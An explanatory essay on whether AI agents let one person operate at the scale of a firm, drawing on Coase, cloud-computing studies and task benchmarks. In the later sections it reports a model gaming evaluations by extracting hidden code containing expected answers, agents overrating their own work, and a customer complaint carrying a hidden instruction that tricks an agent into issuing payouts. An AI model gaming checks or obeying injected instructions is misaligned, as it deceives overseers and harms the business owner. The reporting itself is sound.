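# AI agents and the economic scale of one person compared with an organisation

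## What an organisation can do that one person cannot

AI agents are systems that take a goal from someone and carry out many steps towards it with software tools, such as a web browser or an email account, without needing approval for each step. Some technology executives and investors claim that one person with enough agents can now do what used to take a company. If they are right, the consequences go beyond business, because a company's employees also catch mistakes and sometimes refuse to go along with a bad plan.

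The best-known version of the claim comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI. Confino (2024), in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, reported that Altman told Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian about a betting pool among friends who run technology companies on the year the first one-person billion-dollar company would appear. Altman said such a company "would have been unimaginable without AI and now will happen". Accounts agree on the wording but not on the date. Confino's article, published on 4 February 2024, places the interview at a September conference, presumably in 2023, while Armstrong, in *The One Person Billion Dollar Company*, calls it a February interview. In Armstrong's longer quotation, Altman also expects "10-person companies with billion-dollar valuations pretty soon", so he probably meant valuation rather than yearly sales.

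In April 2026 Altman said that he appeared to have won the bet, thanks to Medvi, an online seller of weight-loss drugs that Matthew Gallagher started from his house in Los Angeles with $20,000 and more than a dozen AI tools. According to The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a syndicated New York Times story, Medvi had sales of $401 million in 2025 and was on course for $1.8 billion in 2026. Kelly (2026), in *We are about to see the greatest boom*, reported that by August 2026 Altman was predicting a record boom in small businesses because AI lowers the barriers of finance and technical skill. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *Revenge Of The Idea Guys*, Altman also told Axios that AI could make one-person companies more practical by handling tasks across many business functions. OpenAI sells AI tools, so these forecasts are partly sales pitches.

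### Handing over a goal

A small online teapot shop has one owner and no staff. When the owner gives a job to someone else, economists call her the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The term predates AI. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which was about company managers, defined an agency relationship as a contract in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some authority to make decisions. Here the agent may be human or artificial.

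Delegation means handing over a task along with some authority. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) stress that someone must also answer for the outcome, so delegation involves more than dividing up a job. They sort tasks by, among other things, how hard the result is to verify, whether anyone can undo the effects, how far success is a matter of taste, and whether the objective is narrow or broad.

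Suppose the owner tells an agent to write an advert for the blue teapot. She can read the draft in a minute. She may send it back twice because it isn't to her taste, but no customer sees the advert until she posts it.

Now suppose she tells the agent to make the shop profitable. The agent has to work out whether the problem is the prices, the postage, the supplier or the teapots. It orders stock, pays for advertising and writes to customers, and she cannot take back an email or easily return four hundred teapots. The result takes months to show, and if profit rises in December, the cause may be Christmas. The instruction also leaves out most of what she cares about, even though profit is a number and so looks like the more objective target of the two. She hasn't told the agent whether cheaper teapots that crack are acceptable, whether this quarter matters more than customers who come back,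 or how much of her savings it may risk.

An instruction to an AI agent can be underspecified, meaning that it omits some of what the person or organisation giving it cares about. Adding detail helps only so far. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) cite an example from the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent must make $1 million on a retail website within a few months from an investment of $100,000. That goal specifies a sum, a deadline and a budget but leaves nearly everything else open. Hadfield and Koh compare this to a problem economists know from contracts, which can never cover every situation that might arise. Employers have always had to work with incomplete contracts, and this incompleteness is part of a well-known explanation of why companies exist.

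### Why there are firms at all

The explanation comes from *The Nature of the Firm* (Coase, 1937), which starts from the question of why anyone pays managers to coordinate work if prices can do it. In the economics of the time, prices coordinated production. If teapots paid better than vases, potters would make teapots without being told to. But a worker inside a firm moves from one department to another because a manager says so.

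Using a market has costs. In his Nobel lecture, *The Institutional Structure of Production*, Coase (1991) listed them: discovering prices, negotiating, drawing up contracts, inspecting the work and settling disputes. Economists call these transaction costs. The shop's owner incurs them again whenever she hires a different freelancer to take photographs.

Employment replaces that string of contracts with a single one. In return for pay, the employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. Coase thought this arrangement especially useful where the buyer cannot know in advance what she will want, because the contract can set the limits and deliberately leave the details for her to decide as the work goes along.

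But managing also has a cost. As a manager takes on more work to organise, each further piece tends to cost more to organise, and more people and materials end up in the wrong place. Jensen and Meckling later defined a related group of costs, agency costs, as the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on guarantees of good conduct, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those best for the principal.

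A firm tends to grow until organising one more transaction inside it costs as much as carrying out the same transaction on the market, or as much as another firm would spend on organising it. Suppose each job the owner buys from a freelancer takes her 30 minutes of searching, haggling and inspecting. Directing an employee takes her 5 minutes for the first job of the week, 10 for the second, 15 for the third and so on, as the jobs begin to interfere with each other. The sixth job takes her 30 minutes either way. The seventh would take 35 minutes inside the shop, so she buys it from a freelancer. Her choice depends on the time she would spend on the next job, not the average or the total, which is what economists mean by deciding "at the margin".

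Agents that make work cheaper to arrange will not necessarily shrink companies. Coase noted in a footnote that most inventions change both the cost of using markets and the cost of organising, and that the telephone would make firms smaller only if it reduced the cost of using markets by more than the cost of organising. The same condition applies to agents, which could find freelancers for the teapot shop but could also help a factory manager supervise three hundred people. Agents also do not make every job cheaper to delegate. Tomašev and colleagues expect easier monitoring to reduce costs for routine tasks, but they think the expense of checking an AI agent could make a human cheaper for high-stakes work.

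### What a company supplies

People get more than coordination from belonging to an organisation. To match a company, the owner of the teapot shop would have to get each of the following from agents or other firms, or provide it herself.

- Hours of labour. A company buys more hours by hiring. Gallagher told the New York Times that he works on Medvi at almost any time when he is not showering, sleeping or with his children, and there the supply ends.
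- Varied skills. A company can employ a lawyer, an accountant and an engineer, and reserve their time for the problems that need them. Chatterji, Rock and Talamàs, in *Transformative AI and Firms*, describe this careful use of scarce expertise as a central purpose of organisations.
- Coordination. Someone makes sure that the advert does not promise a teapot that is out of stock.
- Checking. Fama and Jensen (1983) proposed that large organisations of many types separate the people who propose and carry out decisions from the people who approve and monitor them. In the teapot shop, the owner who wants to place a rash order is also the only person who could stop it.
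- Capital. Agents save wages, but they are not free. Nolan (2026), in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, reports that monthly AI bills at lean start-ups can run into the hundreds of thousands of dollars.
- Reputation. Customers and suppliers deal more readily with a name they trust. Medvi's early website carried a moving strip of news logos that made it look as if Bloomberg and the New York Times had featured the company, when it had only bought advertising there.
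- Legal standing. Jensen and Meckling call most organisations "legal fictions", by which they mean that the law can treat them as individuals. A company can own the stock, sign the lease and owe the debts.
- Continuity. Work goes on when someone is ill, asleep or gone. Maor Shlomo, who set out to build the software business Base44 without staff, had nobody to watch it overnight and set an alarm every two to three hours. One night, Nolan reports, this let him catch a failure within 10 minutes instead of six hours.

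Agents help with some of these eight things much more than others. They can supply hours, skills and much of the coordination, because these consist of work. Even a thousand extra hours of work a week will not directly produce capital, reputation or legal standing. The owner can get legal standing by registering a company of one, but she could have done that long before agents existed.

An agent can do some of the checking, but someone still has to decide whether to believe the agent. J.P. Eggers, a professor of entrepreneurship at New York University, ran an experiment with Microsoft in which business students used AI agents to build start-ups from scratch. The agents handled individual tasks well, but Eggers told Nolan that the students were partly taking the results on faith, because nobody in the room had deep knowledge of so many fields.

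### Four measures of size

Arguments about one-person companies often switch between revenue, headcount, the volume of work and the range of work. Whether Medvi counts as a one-person billion-dollar company depends on the measure. The $1.8 billion is a forecast of a year's sales. The company has taken no outside investment and has no official valuation, so nobody knows whether it is worth a billion dollars. Gallagher employs his brother and uses contractors, and two outside platforms handle the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and compliance. Marginal Revolution's *Sam Altman’s prediction has come through* (2026) counts two closely related people as one. Others reject the success story altogether, including Techdirt in a piece titled *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam*.

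The table sets Medvi beside other companies that Confino, Nolan and The Star mention.

| Company | Year | Employees | Sum | What the sum measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of Fish (dating site) | 2008 | 1 | $10 million | Profit |
| Instagram | 2012 | about 13 | about $1 billion | Purchase price |
| Mojang (maker of Minecraft) | 2014 | about 40 | $2.5 billion | Purchase price |
| WhatsApp | 2014 | about 55 | up to $19 billion | Purchase price |
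| Hims & Hers (online health) | 2025 | 2,442 | $2.4 billion | Sales |
| Medvi | 2026 | 2, plus contractors | $1.8 billion | Forecast sales |

Four of the six reached their size before AI agents existed, so a very large sum alongside a very small staff is weak evidence about agents. Software companies in particular can increase their revenue by serving another million users with hardly any more labour.

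The claim is more about the volume and range of work. An agent adds volume when it answers ten thousand near-identical questions about delivery dates, and range when it also negotiates with the kiln, files the tax return and redesigns the packaging. Operational scale here means how much varied work someone can keep going at once. Income doesn't measure this, because a person can keep a lot of varied work going and earn very little, or earn a fortune from one popular app that involves almost none.

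A solo business has no paid employees, while a solo founder is someone who starts a company without co-founders and may hire any number of people later. American statisticians call a solo business a nonemployer, and the 29.8 million nonemployers in a Census Bureau count that Nolan cites took in about $1.7 trillion, or some $57,000 each on average. Markus Frind, the solo founder of Plenty of Fish, was its only employee in 2008 but had about 75 staff when he sold it in 2015, long after it had stopped being a solo business. Contractors make a solo business harder to define, because they do a company's work without appearing on its payroll. Dan Sutera, a co-founder of the website design company Muse, told Confino that he would put an asterisk beside any one-person billion-dollar company that relied on contractors.

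### More than before, or more than others

Suppose agents let the owner of the teapot shop run a hundred adverts a week instead of ten. Her absolute scale, measured against her own past, has grown tenfold. A large homeware retailer used to run two hundred a week. If the retailer ignores agents, her output rises from a twentieth of the retailer's to half. If it adopts them and also grows tenfold, it runs two thousand, and her output is still a twentieth of the retailer's. In that case her relative scale, measured against organisations that also have agents, does not change, and teapot buyers have no more time to look at adverts than before.

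Chatterji and colleagues apply this reasoning to a future in which AI surpasses people in most intellectual work. They argue that any structure a solo founder creates is likely to face competition from the same cheap AI. Aaron Chatterji was OpenAI's chief economist when the paper appeared, so the paper is useful to compare with the forecasts of OpenAI's chief executive.

Relative scale matters most where people compete for the same customers, and elsewhere an absolute gain can be enough. Dana Snyder, a fundraising consultant with no technical background, spent six months using AI coding tools to build an online adviser for charities. Her intended customers are the roughly 93% of American nonprofits that, by Nolan's account, are too small to afford a human consultant, so she can be useful to them without outgrowing a large consultancy. Likewise, a swindler who can write convincingly to a hundred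 times as many people can find more victims without being bigger than a bank, although the bank's own agents may stop some of the payments.

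## How earlier technologies changed the reach of one person

People hoped that cheap technology would let small operators take on large companies before AI agents existed. James Bessen, who directs a technology policy research group at Boston University, recalls in *How Big Companies Use Technology To Stifle Competition* that business magazines announced a "New Economy" in which low-cost personal computers and software let start-ups compete with big firms. He thinks this was true for some years. Spreadsheets, the web, rented computing, online marketplaces and freelance platforms each made some of what an organisation supplies cheaper for individuals, but large companies could use all of them too.

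### Spreadsheets

A spreadsheet recalculates a whole table when someone changes one figure in it. If the owner of the teapot shop wants to know how higher postage would affect her profit, she only has to change one cell. A company would once have had a clerk rework the ledger. The spreadsheet saves her hours of calculation and supplies a little of an accountant's skill, but she still has to check the figures herself. If she types in the wrong price for clay, every total that depends on it will be wrong, and she has no colleague to notice.

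Some computing technology makes the person who uses it more self-sufficient, and some makes them more dependent on their superiors. In *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization*, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues (2013) consider an employee who can either solve a problem alone or ask someone senior. Technology that makes knowledge easier to get moves decisions down to the employee, as when a nurse with computer help diagnoses complaints that once needed a doctor. Technology that makes it easier to ask moves decisions up to the boss. Ambassadors, for example, once decided matters of war and peace and now take instructions from home.

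To test this they surveyed manufacturers in the United States and Europe about who decided what, and matched the answers to commercial data on the software in each firm's plants between 2000 and 2006. Plant managers had more freedom over investment, hiring and new products in firms with software that combined records of orders, stock and finance, and less in firms with an internal network linking their sites. Each effect was about 0.19 on the study's scale of autonomy. Computer-aided design and manufacturing tools were associated with more independent workers and with more people under each manager. The networks' effect on workers' independence was not statistically significant.

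Firms that already trust their managers might buy different software. Bloom and colleagues therefore also predicted which firms would have the record-keeping software from their distance to Walldorf, the German town where its leading maker began, since new technology tends to spread outwards from its birthplace. The results held up under this test. They come from factories with plenty of staff, so applying them to a shop with no employees is an extrapolation, but a natural one, because an owner with nobody senior to ask gains most from tools that let her work out the answer herself.

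### The web and rented computers

The web let a person selling teapots show them to people in other countries without printing a catalogue or opening a branch there. It made reaching customers cheap, but did little to make strangers notice or trust the shop. At first, starting an internet company also still took capital. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who recalled that anyone building one in the 1990s had to buy servers, networking gear, databases and storage just to get running.

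Cloud computing let people rent computing power instead of buying hardware. From 2006, Amazon rented out storage and processing power in small amounts, and customers could pay for more as demand grew. Andreessen estimated that start-ups came to pay between a hundredth and a thousandth as much as before for each unit of computing.

Ewens and colleagues measured how renting computers through the cloud changed the amount of money founders needed. They took 8,961 American start-ups that received their first venture capital between 2002 and 2010, and compared industries that could make heavy use of the cloud, such as online retail and software, with industries that could not, such as drugs and semiconductors. After 2006, first funding rounds in the cloud-friendly industries were 15% to 27% smaller than they would have been if they had followed the trend in the other industries, a difference of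 roughly $670,000 to $1.3 million. The effect on companies that used the cloud may be larger, because not every firm in the cloud-friendly industries did.

The total capital raised by start-ups that survived three years or more did not change after cloud computing arrived. Renting computing capacity costs more per unit than owning it, so the cloud saved money mainly while a founder was finding out whether anyone wanted the product. Dropbox kept its customers' files on Amazon's machines until 2015, then moved to its own because owning was cheaper at its size.

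Cheaper trials also changed which start-ups investors would fund. In an example from the study, a start-up that passes its first test has a 40% chance of becoming worth $100 million, but the attempt costs a further $10 million. Passing the test is therefore worth $30 million. If the test costs $4 million, an investor should pay for it only when the chance of passing is at least 13.3%. If it costs $2 million, 6.7% is enough. Investors behaved much as this reasoning implies. In the industries exposed to the fall in costs, the number of start-ups receiving first funding rose from about 375 a year to more than 700, while elsewhere it rose from 350 to about 450. Founders in the exposed industries were also younger, and their companies failed more often, but those that reached a second round gained more in value.

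Founders also got less supervision from investors. The chance that a first-round investor took a board seat fell by 14% across all investors, and by 21% among those active before 2006. The cloud therefore made early capital cheaper, but founders lost some of the outside oversight that used to come with it.

Two later studies looked at how firms grew after they were founded. *Cloud Computing and Firm Growth* (2020) isolated the effect of the cloud by using differences in when fast fibre connections reached each postcode. It found that the cloud increased both staff and revenue at young firms, with smaller effects on the size of established ones. *Scaling up to the cloud* (Caldarola and Fontanelli, 2024) took a similar approach to French firms, using lightning strikes, which damage equipment and so slow the spread of good broadband. It found that cloud services raised growth, and did so more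 at smaller firms. The extra benefit to smaller firms came from rented office, accounting and customer-management software, with no such pattern for rented storage or processing power. The surveys covered firms with ten or more employees, so even the smaller firms were much larger than one person.

### Marketplaces and freelance platforms

Online marketplaces such as Etsy and eBay provide sellers with shoppers, a way to take payment and a public record of ratings. The ratings matter most to new sellers, because shoppers who have never heard of a shop can read what earlier buyers thought of it. New sellers can also rely partly on the marketplace's reputation while they build their own. In exchange, sellers pay a fee, follow the marketplace's rules and are listed beside their competitors. Selling online does not favour small sellers in particular. Caldarola and Fontanelli found that French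 firms with e-commerce grew faster, but the link was no weaker for large firms than for small ones.

Freelance platforms such as Upwork let people hire varied skills by the hour. The owner can find a photographer in Lisbon, look at their past work and pay through the site, which reduces the searching and haggling that Coase counted among the costs of using a market. She still has to realise that she needs a photographer, write the brief and judge the pictures. She also has to make sure that the photographer, the web designer and the person writing the adverts present the teapot consistently.

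Coase's argument implies that firms should get smaller if computers mostly reduced the cost of using markets, and early data were consistent with this. Brynjolfsson, Malone and colleagues (1994), in *Does Information Technology Lead to Smaller Firms?*, compared American industries by their investment in information technology and by four measures of firm size, including employees and sales per firm. Heavier investment was followed by a decline in average firm size, which was most pronounced two to three years after the spending.

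The finding does not necessarily mean that any individual's reach grew. The study used industry averages, and a factory can become smaller just by closing its canteen and paying a caterer. Later work points to such outsourcing, including a 1999 study of 549 large public companies, which found that heavier users of information technology made less in-house and bought more from suppliers.

### Why the largest firms grew anyway

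The trend then reversed. *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration* (Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues, 2023) used confidential census records to follow about 5,000 American firms from 2004 to 2013. Spending 1% more per worker on information technology was associated with about 0.1% more sales, and the largest firms gained most. The link with staff numbers was weaker, and it disappeared under methods designed to separate causation from correlation. The paper calls this pattern "scale without mass". A chain that has worked out how to run one branch well can put the method into software and copy it to a thousand others. Walmart, which did this early with its supply chain, grew from 9% of its market in 1987 to 30% around 2000.

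Economists call the winners of this process superstar firms. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, propose that globalisation or new technology shifts sales towards the most productive firms in each industry. The evidence for technology's role is strong. Lashkari, Bauer and Boussard (2024), in *Information Technology and Returns to Scale*, calculate that falling computer prices can explain much of the change in industrial concentration in France. An earlier version of their paper suggests that this is because computing helps firms with the organisational difficulties that come with size, the same difficulties that stop firms growing in Coase's account.

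*Industry Concentration and Information Technology* (Bessen, 2020) attributes most of the rise in industry concentration to software that large companies build for their own use, and finds that the top four firms in each industry benefit disproportionately. *How Software Stifles Competition and Innovation* (Bessen, 2023) reports that firms spend about $240 billion a year on these systems. Walmart uses them to manage more than 100,000 items per store. Big banks use customers' transactions to tailor offers of credit, and the market share of the four largest American banks rose from 14% in 1997 to 20%. The chance that a top-four bank would drop out of that group within four years fell from 14.9% in the 1990s to 10.1% by the 2010s.

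The evidence for small firms and the evidence for large ones conflict less than they seem to, partly because they concern different software. Anyone can rent an accounting package, but Walmart owns its inventory system, and a competitor would need Walmart's data and working habits as well as the code to copy it. A technology built for one large firm can later become available to small ones, as happened when Amazon began renting out the cloud services it had developed for its own shop.

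The 1994 study's timing also matters because its data covered 1976 to 1989, when, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, computers mainly made it cheaper to deal with other companies. Company-wide record systems and data links later made it cheaper to run a large company.

Bessen finds that Americans still start technology companies at a healthy rate, but that after 2000 firms of a given productivity grew only half as fast as their equivalents had in the 1980s and 1990s. An industry can therefore be cheap to enter and still have dominant leaders. In the teapot example, the owner's absolute scale rises while her scale relative to the big retailer falls. This evidence does not measure solo businesses directly, because the American study left out firms with no employees.

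### Thirteen people and a billion dollars

Some very small teams became worth as much as large companies. In 2012, Facebook agreed to buy Instagram, which had about 13 employees, for about $77 million per employee. Two years later, it agreed to pay as much as $345 million per employee for WhatsApp.

Both companies offered one product to a great many people. Instagram's users supplied the photographs, and neither company had to buy, store or post goods. Software let thirteen people serve tens of millions of users with one app, but they could not have kept a single Walmart store stocked. It had increased the amount of work a small team could handle far more than the variety of work.

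### Work that nobody can write down

Chatterji and colleagues describe traditional automation as confined to tasks that someone could spell out in precise steps, such as arithmetic or an assembly-line routine. Much skilled work can't be spelled out this way. A senior lawyer, for example, may sense that a case is going wrong without being able to explain how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi described this kind of knowledge with the phrase "we know more than we can tell". Machine learning avoids this limit by learning patterns from examples, including patterns that nobody has put into words.

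In the teapot shop, a reminder about an unpaid invoice is easy to automate with a rule that sends an email after thirty days. Replying to a customer whose teapot arrived cracked is harder to automate because the right answer depends on the photograph, the tone of the message, whether the customer has complained before and how much goodwill is worth. Older software could store and count such complaints, but the owner had to read them.

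With older tools, she also had to link the steps herself. If breakages were rising, she had to notice the pattern, open the spreadsheet, think of comparing couriers, look up their prices and write to a new one. Each tool did its own step well, but none could use its result to determine the next step. An agent told to reduce breakages can read the complaints, find that most involve one courier, compare the alternatives and draft the letter.

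The difference between agents and earlier tools is arguably only one of degree. Spam filters learned from examples long before anyone sold agents, and by 2014 economists were writing about machines that could do more than follow written rules. Route planners were choosing between roads even earlier. The owner could also always hire a freelancer to use judgement and decide how to do the job.

The comparison with freelancers is the strongest of these points. The others concern systems that exercised something like judgement, but only within a single task their makers had chosen. A spam filter cannot deal with couriers, even after ten years of improvement. An agent can at least attempt a job that nobody prepared it for, such as investigating breakages, though perhaps poorly. The invoice program cannot begin that job, however fast the computer. Owners of older software also had to find, set up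 and connect another tool for each new kind of job, whereas an agent replaces much of that set-up with an instruction. This is a difference in kind from earlier software, and it affects the range of work a small team can do, where small teams had gained least.

People will probably delegate some decisions to machines more readily than others. Chatterji and colleagues see the possible effect on executive decisions as a core difference between very advanced AI and other digital technologies, but they expect people to hand over tasks with a measurable objective more readily. A shop, for example, can count breakages more easily than it can measure whether it should be selling teapots at all.

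Using an agent differs from hiring a person only in degree, because it is cheaper and faster. The owner could have paid someone to spend two days investigating the breakages, but a dozen cracked teapots a month would never have justified the fee.

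## How agents turn an open-ended goal into finished work

Suppose the owner of the teapot shop gives an agent access to her email, order records and courier account, and tells it to reduce breakages from the usual dozen a month. The agent has to interpret the instruction, split it into smaller jobs, pass some of those to other agents, use other companies' software, keep notes, test the result and report back. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, the framework Tomašev and colleagues published in February 2026, proposes rules for most of these stages. It describes how delegation should work, so evidence on how often agents fail has to come from elsewhere.

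### From a goal to a list of jobs

The agent could reduce breakages by changing couriers, buying thicker boxes or taking the most fragile teapot off sale. Only the owner knows that many customers come to the shop for that teapot. At this stage she has to tell the agent which products must stay, how much extra she will pay per parcel and whom it may write to.

Even strong models can misjudge what a goal requires. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it focused on poorly chosen measures of success. An agent with the same weakness might count complaints instead of broken teapots, and mistake a fall in complaints for progress when customers have only stopped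 reporting the breakages.

Asking the owner would often prevent this, but Tomašev and colleagues observe that current systems tend to comply with any request that does not trigger a safety rule. They want agents to stop and ask for clarification when a request is permitted but ambiguous.

Under the framework's rule for splitting a goal into jobs, called contract-first decomposition, the agent may hand over a job only if someone can check the outcome precisely. Otherwise, the agent keeps splitting the job until each piece can be checked with an available method. It could not hand over "Find out why the teapots break", but it could hand over "List every damaged order since January with its courier, box size and teapot", because the owner can compare ten rows with the original emails.

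Some pieces still can't be checked, such as whether a plainer, stronger box would put off people buying presents, so the owner has to judge those herself. Splitting can also go wrong when every piece is right but the pieces don't fit together. For example, a bigger box might be chosen in one job while courier prices are collected for the old one in another. Each handover also takes time to specify and check, so very small jobs are quicker to do directly.

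### Helpers, tools and accounts

The lead agent can pass jobs to sub-agents, which take their instructions from another agent. Tomašev and colleagues want each handover to set the sub-agent's role, its budget, how often it must report and whether it may delegate further. The owner mainly sets an overall budget and decides how much delegation to allow.

Long chains of delegation fail easily. If the lead agent asks a second agent for the best courier for fragile goods, and the second asks a third for the cheapest courier, the third can do as asked and still return the wrong answer. The lead agent may not see the third at all. Under the framework, the second agent checks the third's work and signs a report on it, which helps only if the second agent is good at checking.

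Agents need software to act. According to OpenAI, its GPT-6 Astra model can fill in online forms, update customer records and organise a calendar. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took roughly 75 minutes. Agents can do better when they connect directly to business software instead of clicking through screens. Gjorgjievski (2026), in *Fable 5 vs. GLM-5.2 on real-world agentic tasks*, connected two models to 17 live accounts, including Gmail, Salesforce and Slack, and gave them 47 tasks. Anthropic's Fable 5 completed all of them, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, completed 45. The test comes from Composio, which sells such connections, and the tasks were discrete jobs, not the running of a business.

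The owner has to supply the accounts, passwords and spending limits. Under the framework, each sub-agent gets only the permissions its own job needs, so the one that reads complaints can open emails but cannot send them or issue refunds. Without that division, a customer could hide an instruction in a complaint and trick an agent with valid access into paying out, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem. Even without an attacker, a large toolset makes an agent more likely to invent a tool or misuse one, as Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*.

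### Notes, tests and the report back

Reducing breakages takes weeks, but a language model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. To continue a job in a new session, the agent needs a written record of what it has tried and what others have agreed. Tomašev and colleagues call long-term memory an open research problem. A wrong note can do more damage than a missing one. If the agent records a courier's provisional quote as an agreed price, every later session will build on that mistake. The owner also has to supply whatever nobody wrote down, such as a discount a courier's manager once promised her over the phone.

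Testing the result is hard because an improvement can be due to chance. Suppose breakages fall from 12 to 7 in the month after the shop changes couriers. If the true rate were still 12 a month and breakages happened independently, about 9% of months would have 7 or fewer. The agent should wait for another month's figures before it declares success.

Agents also sometimes pass a test without doing the work. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted such attempts. The owner can guard against this by choosing a measure that the agent cannot edit, such as the number of replacement teapots she sends out.

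The framework lists several ways to verify work at the final handover. The owner can inspect the result, pay a trusted third party to audit it, or in special cases rely on a mathematical proof that a computation ran correctly or on agreement among independent checkers. A small business will mostly depend on the first two, and a polished report makes inspection harder. One freelance project in the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* called for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, but only someone who opened the 3D file would have found that the model was crude and malformed.

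### How errors add up

Suppose the breakage job takes 100 steps, the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result. The chance that all 100 succeed is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. To have an 80% chance of getting all 100 right, the agent would need to get each step right almost 99.8% of the time.

Most real jobs allow an agent to correct some of its mistakes. For example, it can notice that an email has bounced and send it again. If it catches and repairs half its mistakes, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% per step to 0.5%.

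| Share of mistakes caught and repaired | Chance that 100 steps end well |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| Half | 61% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 99% | 99% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its mistakes therefore does as well as one that makes a tenth as many. The timing of repairs matters too. If the owner discovers mistakes only at the end and has the agent start again, up to three attempts give a 75% chance of a clean run, but they take about 200 steps on average and require a final check that catches every mistake. Starting again also won't restore the old courier's contract once the agent has cancelled it. Tomašev and colleagues would let agents retry automatically after a failure they can undo, but have them stop or call a person when an irreversible, high-stakes step fails.

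In practice, mistakes cluster on particular tasks, whereas the calculation assumes they are independent, like rolls of a die. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, a 2025 model, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only on the tasks with mixed results.

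A second agent can look for mistakes that the first one overlooks. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tend to overrate their own output, and got better results by adding a critic agent that opened the files, compared them with the client's brief and sent the work back for revision. But AI checkers also miss many mistakes. When the center tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge, the AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.25%. People had therefore rejected at least about 65% of the projects that the AI judge accepted. The AI judge had matched people's overall acceptance rate for the older models used to calibrate it, but it was inaccurate on newer ones.

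### How long a task agents can finish

METR measures an agent's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. Agents are typically several times faster than the expert on tasks they complete. METR fits a curve to each agent's successes and failures across tasks of different lengths. The agent's 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which its predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%.

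The 80% horizon is always shorter. In a note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the relation as

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

where β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If an agent's 50% horizon is 40 hours and β is 1, its 80% horizon is 10 hours. If β is 0.6, it is only about 4 hours. A business owner will usually care more about the 80% figure, and even that allows one failure in five.

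METR published its newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The figure presumably refers to the 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, which METR usually reports first. Progress has been faster than even some well-informed forecasters expected. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March one had already reached about 12 (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

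Long horizons are hard to measure exactly. The March estimate ranged from 5.3 to 66 hours, and most of the human times in the new set of tasks were estimated rather than measured. A tenfold increase in horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

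A larger doubt is whether the horizons apply to ordinary work. METR's established tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and METR compares them to what a new hire or contractor with little background knowledge could do. Results inside companies are much lower. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures from two AI companies to estimate 80% horizons on real work. Faisal gives the results as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates from METR's chart for matching models were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours.

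Naam's comparison depends on converting general benchmark scores into METR horizons, and some of the tasks that employees hand over may be impossible for anyone. Neither problem seems likely to explain a gap of thirtyfold or more. The teapot shop's jobs are simpler than AI research, but like office work, they depend on things the agent has not been told.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that clients commissioned. Its 240 projects, from 358 freelancers, are worth $144,000 in total according to The Decoder. They include architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Human judges compare each agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent does at least as well as the professional.

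By July 2026 the highest rate was 15.8%, from Fable 5. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. The best agent at the test's launch in October 2025 scored 2.5%. Early reports gave Fable 5's score as 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that US export controls had interrupted the test after 218 projects, and that the rate would still have been 14.6% if the agent had failed all the remaining projects. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the current rate is probably higher.

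The agents had up to 24 hours per project and a full set of professional software. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, while a freelancer earned $600 for the average project. The actual cost was lower because Fable 5 spent less than $150 on many projects, but someone also has to separate the acceptable results from the rest.

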